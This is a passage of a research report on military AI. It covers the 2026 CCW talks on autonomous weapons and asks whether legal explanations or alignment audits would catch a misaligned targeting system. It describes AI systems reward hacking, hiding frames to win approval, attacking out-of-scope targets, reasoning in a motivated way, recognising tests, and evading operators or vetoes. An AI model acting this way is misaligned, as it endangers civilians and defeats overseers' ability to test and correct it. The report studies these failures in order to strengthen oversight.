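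The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The chair summarised it at a preparatory meeting the following week, which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes. He said the measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and their anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is good evidence that the report kept the weaker wording on understanding. His summary does not mention explainability, predictability, reliability or traceability, so it does not settle whether the report kept "predictable" and "traceable", which the United States and Israel wanted removed when the last day of negotiations began.

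If only the word "explainable" was lost, the damage to the legal argument is limited. In the September debate, Brazil connected predictability and reliability to the duty to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, and connected explainability and traceability to accountability. Commanders and reviewers mostly need predictability and reliability. Investigators depend more on records than on explanations, so losing "traceable" would do more harm.

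Even the surviving wording has limited force. The recommendation on understanding used "should", which in these drafts marks advice rather than a duty. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that it saw no new legal obligations in the text, and that references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey also insisted that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data. That would matter to a state that has to review a weapon it buys abroad.

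### The November conference

The report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Jurist reports that by the middle of the conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Austria had argued in September that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would solve nothing.

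The conference nevertheless ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already governs these weapons. In September it had also said that such weapons could significantly reduce the harm done in war, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. These objections apply to any new standard, so a better definition of "explainable" would not have changed Russia's position.

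States agreed instead that the group would spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument. They will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a binding treaty. Supporters of "explainable" can try to restore the word under the new mandate, but its opponents can still block it because decisions require consensus.

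The instrument may also exclude much of the software now in use. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari, quotes the adopted description of these weapons as systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Tools such as Gospel and Maven, which leave the decision to people, seem to fall outside it. But Sari notes that the description depends on what a combination of components can do, not on what its designers intended. If a network of sensors and software can pass targets directly to an autonomous weapon, its parts might count as components of that weapon, which might require states to review them under Article 36. Sari finds it unclear whether the group meant this.

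## What it takes to detect misaligned behaviour

The national policies and the Geneva drafts mostly call for people to know what a system can do, where it fails and what effects it will have. This knowledge covers how well the system performs its intended task. But a misaligned system pursues an aim nobody intended, and it can do harm by performing a different task well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), a government body that tests advanced models, defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it stays within the limits people have set.

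Suppose an army uses a language model to search drone footage for military trucks and write a short case for striking each one, which an analyst approves or rejects. A strike on a school bus could have four quite different causes:

- In a case of error, the tool takes the bus for a troop carrier because of its roof rack.
- In a malfunction, the tool correctly finds a troop carrier, but a software fault attaches the coordinates of a bus a kilometre away.
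- In a case of misuse, an officer who wants the bus destroyed feeds the tool false reports about it.
- In a case of misalignment, the tool has learned to win approvals instead of finding military vehicles. It leaves out the frames that show children boarding, because analysts reject targets with children nearby.

AISI distinguished misuse from misalignment in August 2026. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), AISI warned of harm from agents that "take unintended action beyond their authorized scope" as well as from people who deliberately misuse models.

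The tool could have acquired its aim without anyone intending it. If developers used approval as a stand-in for correctness, rewarding the tool during training for each recommendation that an analyst approved, a misleading recommendation that gained approval earned as much reward as a correct one. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

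"Aim" here describes a pattern of behaviour and does not imply consciousness. One practical sign of an aim is that the system changes its methods to reach the same result. If the army starts to demand three frames per target and the tool picks three without children, it is pursuing approval. The legendary tank detector that sorted photographs by brightness could not adapt in this way, so its fault is more naturally called a wrong rule than a wrong aim, though the boundary is not sharp. Anthropic published a study in early 2026 on whether models will fail by pursuing unintended goals or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. Incoherent failures should be scattered, whereas a tool that seeks approval will tend to make errors that make approval more likely.

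### Why correct outputs can hide a wrong aim

When a real troop carrier drives along an empty road, a tool that selects military targets and a tool that selects whatever is likely to be approved will both recommend it as a target. An auditor can tell which kind of tool it is only from cases where the two would give different outputs. Random checks easily miss such cases when they are rare. If they make up 0.1% of the total, 1,000 random checks have a 37% chance of including none.

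More checks may not help, though, because a test may contain no cases where aiming for approval and aiming to be right lead to different behaviour. The two aims differ only where the person approving the target can be fooled. Ordinary tests leave those cases out, since testers need cases whose right answer they know in order to score the tool. If the tool also predicts that they know the answer, the way to win their approval is to be right.

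Testers can build cases in which a tool with the wrong aim would behave differently from one with the intended aim. For example, they can give the tool footage of a bus that it could misrepresent as a troop carrier by omitting some frames. But they must first guess what the wrong aim might be, just as the researchers who found the brightness shortcut knew to look for it. A capable model may also recognise that the case is a test.

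### Behavioural audits

In a behavioural audit, researchers put a model in many such situations, usually with simulated tools, and search the records for actions that its instructions did not permit. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an aim planted in a language model. They trained the model to write whatever would score highly with reward models, which are programs that score answers during training, even where those scores were mistaken. The training documents described 52 invented faults in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The researchers trained the model to exploit some of these faults and conceal its aim, and it also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents.

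Four teams who did not know the aim then had three days to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send messages and read the replies, and it failed. One team's failure with one model is weak evidence about how often such audits fail, but it fits the argument that outputs alone may not reveal an aim. The successful teams also had the advantage that the training data contained documents about the planted aim. Such documents may not exist when a model picks up an aim by accident.

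AISI studied models without a planted aim after Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took unsanctioned actions against real people during one of its security tests in July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes an audit of eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target and began after several failed attempts to solve it. The researchers recorded how often a model tried to attack someone outside the exercise's scope, and what reasons it wrote down when it chose not to.

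| Model | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
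| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the exercise |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 scored the same, but GPT-5.5 might well go further in an easier setting, because it was stopped mostly by obstacles.

These figures are hard to interpret because a model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort them in either direction. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. Newer Anthropic models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models behave better or only recognise tests better. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might therefore attack less often if it believed the consequences were real, although the attacks broke its instructions either way.

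In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes an earlier example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour because it had recognised that it was in a test. This report's calculation for an armed vehicle with 300 clean trials assumed that the vehicle would behave in service as it did in testing. A model that can tell testing from service may break that assumption, and running more of the same trials would not solve the problem.

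Developers can also make an audit unreliable by training the model on similar cases. Anthropic found in 2026 that training a model on cases like those in one misalignment test lowered its misalignment score on that test but not on separate audits. The company called such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect but not much rarer. Auditors therefore need some scenarios that the developers have never trained on.

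### Asking the model

A quicker check is to ask a model whether an action would be acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues, in findings published by AISI in October 2026, compared such answers with what models then did. When a long task fills the space a model has for text, software replaces the earlier text with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before a decisive step in the July run and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. Starting from each version, they either asked the model about the target or let it continue in a simulation.

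After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run when the researchers let it continue the task. When they added a further section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, which may have behaved better partly because it suspected an alignment test. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models.

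Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this. Whatever the cause, a model that correctly answers every question about its limits may still exceed them. The targeting tool might correctly explain why nobody should conceal children from an analyst, then leave out the frames that show them.

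### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models generate intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An auditor can read these steps for signs that a model is pursuing the wrong goal, but they do not always reflect how the model reached its answer or action.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. They looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, which suggested the hint had influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. They also trained a model on tasks where a planted flaw let it score well with wrong answers. It learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six set-ups it mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases.

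A model's written reasoning can reveal a recurring behaviour even if it usually omits the real reason for a decision. If it includes the real reason 25% of the time, and each case is independent of the others, the chance that it does so at least once in ten cases is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. At 2%, the chance is only about 18%. Reading the reasoning is therefore better for discovering that a model sometimes behaves in a certain way than for ruling out that behaviour in a single decision.

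Hints are also an unusually hard test, because a model can use them without writing anything down. Researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that written reasoning remains informative when a task is too complex for the model to do without it. A tool that has to compare 40 frames to find the least incriminating ones might well leave some trace of the comparison in its written reasoning.

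That protection may be weakening. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cited OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Other experiments test faithfulness by altering the reasoning or the question. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If corrupting a vital step does not change the answer, the model probably did not depend on that step. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions, such as a model arguing for the same answer to two questions that logically require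 different answers. It found that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

Reasoning can also be accurate but leave out what an auditor needs. *Lie to Me* cites research that separates faithfulness from "monitorability", because models that appear faithful can be hard to monitor if they omit key factors. For example, the targeting tool could write only true sentences about the bus and never mention the children.

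Järviniemi and colleagues found such omissions. Explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. An auditor who searched the text for such reasoning would have missed at least four in ten of each model's attacks.

When Mythos 5 did consider the target, it often concluded that the person was simulated, which would have made the attack permissible. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and found that all of them supported this conclusion. If these had been honest errors of fact by a model that was bad at weighing evidence, some should have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made these mistakes more often than less capable Anthropic models did. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to complete the task, though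 they describe their evidence about the cause as indirect.

Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that its monitoring software would probably not have flagged similar behaviour by Mythos 5, because the written justification made the actions seem acceptable.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies a model's internal computations to try to find out how it produces its outputs. Much of this research looks for the steps between input and output, unlike the attribution and saliency methods that score parts of a picture. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) explains, researchers can both read a model's internal numbers and test their explanations by changing those numbers and seeing what happens to the output.

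Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did both with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Single units in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the method works through a more readable copy:

1. Train a replacement model with components called features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. This one had 30 million.
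2. For a given prompt, trace which features influence which others on the way to the answer.
3. Discard the minor influences and group the remaining features by meaning.
4. Return to the original model, suppress or replace a group, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

The prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the trace ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that a step representing the state contributed to the answer.

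They then asked the model to add 36 and 59. It answered 95 and, when they asked how, described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the trace showed two paths, one estimating that the sum was near 92 and the other determining from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it must end in 5. Together these gave 95. The researchers found that the same 6-and-9 feature was active when the model had to supply the year 1995 in a journal citation. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the final digit of the year changed from 5 to 8, as expected, since 9 and 9 make 18.

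The model's explanation of how it added was plausible but unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe addition from explanations in its training text but learns to add by a separate process. Nobody had trained the model to deceive, and its sum was right, so an unfaithful explanation alone is not a sign of a wrong aim.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. They chose their published examples from these successes. The replacement model also does not perfectly reproduce the original model, so the interventions on the original matter a great deal.

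For the targeting tool, researchers would look for features that represent whether an analyst will approve, then suppress them and see whether the missing frames reappeared. If the frames did reappear, that would be evidence of misalignment, because it would show that these features determine which frames the tool leaves out. Finding the features would not be enough, since a well-behaved tool might also represent what analysts think.

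A technique that needs fewer resources is the probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal numbers to estimate whether a certain behaviour is under way. Developers train it on runs where they already know whether the behaviour occurred. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes detect it as the model runs. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

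Probes also have the same base-rate problem as truck detectors. Suppose a probe catches 95% of misaligned runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one run in 10,000 is misaligned, about 100 of every 101 alerts will be false. That many false alerts may be acceptable if people have time to examine the flagged runs, but hardly if each alert halts an operation.

Newer methods translate a model's internal state into ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one model to describe the internal numbers in words and a second to rebuild the numbers from those words. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had registered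 that it was in a test but had not written this down. In a benchmark where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data, which Marks and colleagues' successful teams had been able to see.

The descriptions can still be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful or readable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods.

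### What researchers now claim for interpretability

Few leading researchers now present interpretability as a way to certify that a model is safe. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), Nanda wrote that he did not expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". One of his reasons is that it is very hard to prove a negative. Researchers can test a mechanism for deception if they find one, but when they find none, they may have overlooked it.

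A clean result still counts for something, and how much depends on how often the method misses. If π is the probability before the audit that a model has a wrong aim, *m* is the share of wrong aims that the audit misses, and the audit never raises a false alarm, then

$$P(\text{wrong aim} \mid \text{clean audit}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)}$$

If the prior probability π of a wrong aim is 10%, a clean result from an audit that misses a quarter of wrong aims lowers it to about 2.7%. A clean result from an audit that misses 80% lowers it only to about 8.2%. Clean results from two audits that each miss a quarter would lower it to 0.7%, provided their misses are independent. Experiments with planted aims can estimate the miss rate *m*, but only for aims like the planted ones. For example, an audit that found every planted preference for chocolate might still miss a tool's tendency to hide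 the presence of children.

This arithmetic fits Nanda's view that interpretability is worth investing in as one tool among several. The broadcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, summarised him as believing that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". In December 2025 Nanda, Lewis Smith and other members of the Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems where they could measure progress. Nanda cited the work on Claude Sonnet's recognition of tests as a good example of this approach, because a simple edit to the model's internal numbers had been more useful there than more complex methods.

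Lindsey's update of December 2026 describes a similar change at Anthropic. His team used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. It now prioritises work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned behaviour that is not evident from a model's text and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after the event. Lindsey argues that this work has become more urgent because written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. That is a reason to want better internal monitoring, but it does not answer Nanda's objection that nobody can be sure such monitoring has caught everything.

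Some researchers are more hopeful about full understanding. In *Already Clean*, a 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire disputes the common view that networks pack many unrelated concepts into the same units. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that about 90% of its units seemed to have one main job, while 2 to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If that holds for other models, researchers might be able to read them without first building an imperfect copy. This remains a working hypothesis, and a unit with one clear job could still serve many different aims. Auditors could test the approach by checking whether reading units directly helps them find planted aims they would otherwise miss.

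## Whether explanations made for the law would reveal a misaligned system

Lawyers and alignment researchers both want people to understand military AI, but they rarely write about each other's problem. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, a 2025 article from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, observes that AI researchers talk about alignment and reward hacking while diplomats talk about accountability and humanitarian law. The following comparison is this report's own inference from the two literatures.

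| Question | Explanation for the law | Search for misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks? | Weapons reviewers, commanders, investigators | Developers, outside auditors, government testers |
| When? | Before fielding, before an attack, after a strike | During training, before release, throughout use |
| About what? | What the system does in given conditions, and with what effects | What aim its behaviour serves, including in conditions nobody has tested |
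| How faithful must the answer be? | Enough to support a forecast or a check of the target | It must report real causes, because a merely plausible answer could hide the aim |
| Can the system react to being examined? | Reviewers usually assume that it cannot | Auditors have to assume that it might |

Reviewers developed their methods for weapons, such as shells, that behave the same way whether or not someone is measuring them. Many AI systems also behave this way.

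### A detector that relies on the background

The truck detector that learned to rely on the road surface is one of them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives a similar example, a targeting model that was trained in forest and misidentifies vehicles in desert. The legal requirement can lead to the discovery of this fault, because a reviewer who must forecast how a system will perform on new terrain has reason to order trials there. Trials can reveal the detector's dependence on the road because it gives the same output for the same image whether or not it is being observed.

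An alignment audit would add little, because the detector applies a wrong rule and has no goal that it would pursue by other means. The auditors' tools could still help. If researchers found an internal feature for dirt roads, and suppressing it made the score for "military truck" fall sharply, the reviewer would know which trials to order.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated test at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference. According to the society's account, which Willison (2023) quotes, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision on each attack. Training had reinforced destroying the sites, so the drone attacked the operator, whose refusals prevented it from doing so. PolitiFact adds that, in Hamilton's story, the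 drone was then trained not to kill the operator and instead destroyed the communication tower that the operator used.

None of this happened. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that on 2 June the society added a notice saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. In Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, Hamilton says that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how often drones behave this way, but it does show how a reward can go wrong.

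Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites, earns ten points for each one it destroys, and fires unless it receives a no-go. The operator would forbid four of the ten strikes. If the drone acts against the operator or the tower before the first decision, it scores as follows:

| What the drone does | Original reward | With a 50-point penalty for attacking the operator | Original reward, but firing requires a "go" |
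|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Attacks the operator | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The penalty makes attacking the operator worse than obeying, but destroying the tower still scores highest. Requiring a "go" works better because silence no longer counts as permission. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes software that could enforce such a rule from outside the AI model by checking each proposed action and blocking any that lacks authorisation. The drone would still have some incentive to cheat, since it could score 100 by misleading the operator into approving all ten strikes.

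A weapons reviewer who looked only at what the drone destroyed in enemy territory might find nothing wrong, because every missile site is a military objective. However, the operator may veto a strike because civilians are nearby, and attackers must call off an attack if the expected civilian harm becomes excessive. The reviewer therefore has a legal reason to test whether the drone obeys the veto. If the trials give the drone no way around the veto, it will obey every time. Alignment auditors would deliberately give it a way around, and a reviewer testing for legal compliance would detect the problem only by doing the same.

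Explanations of individual targets might not reveal a misaligned system. A heat map that highlights the tower shows only that the drone recognised a tower. A useful explanation would have to show that the drone selected the tower because destroying it would stop the no-go orders.

A system can learn a strategy that breaks the law. The Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* describes a hypothetical software agent that defends a network. The agent learns to misuse protected medical or humanitarian symbols because an enemy acting in good faith stops its attack when it sees them. It would score well on the measure used to train it. A lawyer would recognise the breach at once, but might not think to test for it without knowing that trained agents find such shortcuts.

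### A planner that recognises tests

Armed forces are starting to acquire software that could be much harder to test. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, whose AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that test results for such agents can satisfy a procedure without justifying claims about how the agents will behave in the field. They based this on a comparison of the methods' assumptions with the properties of agents, and ran no experiments of their own.

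One of those assumptions is that the objective stays fixed. A planner may move a target up its list because new intelligence has arrived, or because it has wrongly inferred what the commander wants. Richard and colleagues point out that the two changes can look identical from outside.

A planner that behaves differently in tests than in use is a worse problem. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, compares such models to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Ferrara's definition has three parts: some property of the input distinguishes tests from real use, the system's behaviour changes with that property without anyone disclosing it, and the system therefore scores better in tests than in use. Ferrara argues that ordinary training can produce this behaviour without anyone designing it.

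Suppose a language model that plans strikes reports nearby civilians whenever it recognises a test, but omits them in a share *p* of missions when it does not. It recognises a share *q* of the test missions and never mistakes a real mission for a test. A trial then exposes the fault with probability (1 − *q*)*p*, so the 95% upper bound after *n* clean trials becomes

$$p \le \frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{1-q} \approx \frac{3}{n(1-q)}$$

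If the planner never recognises a test, 300 clean trials give a bound of 1%. If it recognises 90% of tests, the bound is about 10%, and the reviewer would need about 3,000 clean trials to bring it back to 1%. If it recognises 99% of tests, the bound is 99%, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from the 300 trials.

Reviewers do not know *q*, and counting how often a planner writes that it may be in a test could understate *q*. Ferrara cites a 2025 experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at distinguishing evaluations from real use, where guessing would score 0.5. The score shows that the model could often tell the difference when asked, but not that it behaved differently as a result.

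Ferrara proposes to look for the cue by changing one possible signal at a time. Testers could give the planner the same drone footage twice, first with a map of a known training area and then with an ordinary map, or first from an evaluator's account and then from an analyst's. If its reports omit the civilians only when the footage comes from the analyst's account, the testers have found the cue. This method finds only cues that the testers think to vary, and Ferrara acknowledges that a model might learn to detect the probing.

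Ferrara distinguishes these models from systems that merely do badly in unfamiliar conditions, because in those systems no property of the input controls the change. This distinction is not clear-cut, because the truck detector's answers also depend on a property of the input, the road surface. If the army tests it on dirt and uses it on asphalt, it seems to fit all three parts of the definition. The detector differs from these models in how it responds when testers change the conditions. It keeps following the road surface, so trials on asphalt expose the problem, whereas a planner that can recognise tests in many ways may recognise the new trials as well.

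Explanations made for the law would probably not reveal this planner's misalignment before it entered service. Its explanations of its test recommendations could be complete and faithful, because it did take civilians into account in those cases. An alignment audit would be more likely to reveal the misalignment, particularly if auditors can detect from the model's internals that it recognises when it is being tested, but the audit could also fail.

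Records could expose the planner later. An army could compare the planner's reports from real missions with the original footage, much as researchers at West Virginia University discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions by measuring cars on the road. To avoid waiting for a wrongful strike, the army could first run the planner alongside human staff on real operations without letting anyone act on its output. This suggestion is inferred from the Volkswagen case, and the planner might still find signs that nobody was using its work.

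### A system that carries out an unlawful order

Suppose a commander orders the planner to schedule strikes on a town's waterworks to drive out the inhabitants. Additional Protocol I prohibits such strikes. The planner finds the best times and weapons, and faithfully explains that it selected the pumping stations because the commander named them.

If alignment means acting as the user intends, the planner is aligned and an audit would find no misalignment. The explanation required by law would still reveal the problem, because anyone who reads it alongside the order can see that the attack is unlawful. The problem may not emerge at the weapons review, which covers only a system's expected use. The commander's legal adviser is best placed to catch it before the strike, and investigators are best placed to catch it afterwards.

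Some authors define alignment more broadly. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) says that a military system's actions and recommendations must stay within the bounds of lawful orders, which would make the obedient planner misaligned. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) calls for evaluators to measure whether models tend to apply the law when they act, as well as whether they can reason about it.

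In an early test, *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) gave eight leading language models requests that explicitly violated international humanitarian law. Most models refused, though some explained their refusals less clearly than others. A real order may be harder to recognise as unlawful, because a commander may call a pumping station an "enemy supply node".

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) came closer to testing planning by having language models act as agents in a simulated conflict lasting several turns. The measures included the rates at which each model selected civilian targets and dual-use targets, which serve both civilian and military purposes. A reviewer could use such rates as behavioural evidence. But a simulated war may be easy to recognise as a simulation, so the rates could be misleading in the same way as other tests.

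A planner that refuses unlawful orders will also refuse some lawful ones by mistake, and armed forces may not want a supplier's model to be able to refuse orders. Formal limits on a model also do not determine how people will use it. *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US military officials turned to Claude for advice on targeting hours after President Trump had blacklisted Anthropic.

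### Measures that serve both purposes

Good records, varied tests, repeated reviews and well-informed users help with both problems. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) calls for assessing whether military AI is fit for purpose under actual conditions of use. Such an assessment would help a lawyer who wants to know the weapon's effects and an auditor who wants to see how the system behaves outside an obvious test.

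Repeated reviews need a trigger, and software updates may not be enough. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea while officers change shifts. The agent passes on notes that mix its own earlier inferences with sensor observations, without marking which is which. These notes can change its later behaviour without a software update, so a rule that reopens the review only after an update would not be triggered by such changes.

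Like the ICRC, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) calls for a new review whenever learning in the field changes a system's behaviour. It proposes a legal registry that would check a system's identity and state at intervals, but leaves the registry's use for lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

An army could detect such changes by keeping a frozen copy of the approved system, including its starting memory, and giving it some of the same inputs as the system in the field. Richard and colleagues list this among the possible methods. Agents vary from run to run, so the army must first measure how much the copy's choices normally vary. Suppose two runs of the frozen copy select different first targets in 20 of 100 missions. There is little reason to worry if the fielded system differs from the copy in 22 of 100, but if it differs in 45, someone should find out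 why. A lawyer would want to know whether the approval still applies, and an alignment researcher would want to know whether the system's aim has drifted.

Investigators may not be able to answer either question from logs alone, because logs show what a system read and did but not which item caused the change. They can sometimes find the cause by replaying a mission with one item removed. For example, the targeting tool's memory might contain a note that analysts reject targets near schools. If the tool omits frames of children when the note is present and includes them when it is removed, the note contributed to the omission. That finding would help explain a strike to an inquiry and would be evidence that the tool was pursuing the wrong goal.

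Users help by noticing behaviour that does not fit what they know of the system. Richard and colleagues want armed forces to record operators' reasons for rejecting recommendations. If one officer complains that a report left out a school bus, the omission may look like an isolated error, but 30 such complaints in a month would justify an audit.

### Good explanations of a system with a wrong aim

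An explanation made for the law may not reveal a misaligned system, because it can serve its legal purpose without giving the system's real reason. A tool might recommend a van as a target because analysts nearly always approve vans, but link to footage of two men loading a mortar into it. The commander can judge the target from the footage and attack it lawfully without knowing why the tool recommended it.

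Suppose the same tool recommends 100 lawful, well-documented targets but leaves out 20 more important ones because analysts take longer to approve them. Each explanation would satisfy a lawyer, and no strike would break the law. Only someone who compared the list with everything the tool had seen would notice that it was favouring targets that are quick to approve. Explanations of recommendations are therefore a poor way to find misalignment that affects what a system leaves out.

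Satisfactory explanations could even make a system's wrong aim harder to notice. In the experiments on human reliance, explanations often made people more likely to accept bad advice, and training that rewards approvals will favour explanations that win them, whether or not they are accurate. Requiring an explanation for every recommendation could therefore give a misaligned tool another means of persuasion. This is an inference from those experiments and from how reward-based training works, and it still needs to be tested with a military system.

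Using AI to check the explanations does not solve this. Richard and colleagues cite research in which language models graded recorded runs of other AI agents. Changing an agent's written reasoning while keeping its actions the same raised the graders' false positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues conclude that such graders are better for exploring and sorting cases than for certifying a system.

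As a safeguard, an army could have a second team judge a random sample of targets from the original footage without seeing the tool's explanations. If that team rejects many targets that the first team approved, the first team may be trusting the explanations too much.

### Alignment audits as evidence in a weapons review

Article 36 does not prevent a reviewer from considering an alignment audit. Buchan writes that reviewers must be able to understand how a system's developers trained it and what the tests found, and may need to consult the company that made it. If an audit finds that a planner conceals civilians from analysts, that finding bears directly on the effects of the planner's expected use.

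*Rethinking Technological Readiness* goes further and calls alignment arguably the foremost criterion for judging whether a military AI system is ready. It suggests that a system might pass if extensive testing shows that it doesn't violate certain constraints, though it accepts that complete assurance is arguably impossible. A misaligned planner could meet that standard if it recognised when it was being tested. The paper also expects software to scan a system's decision logs for signs that its objective has changed, which might catch such a planner in service.

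A reviewer should give more weight to an audit that finds a problem than to one that finds nothing, because nobody knows precisely how many wrong aims an audit would miss. If suppressing an internal feature makes the missing frames reappear, the reviewer has strong grounds to restrict or refuse the tool.

The audit must also cover the whole system that the army will use. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. The experiment did not involve a command system, but it shows that passing separate audits does not establish that models are safe in combination.

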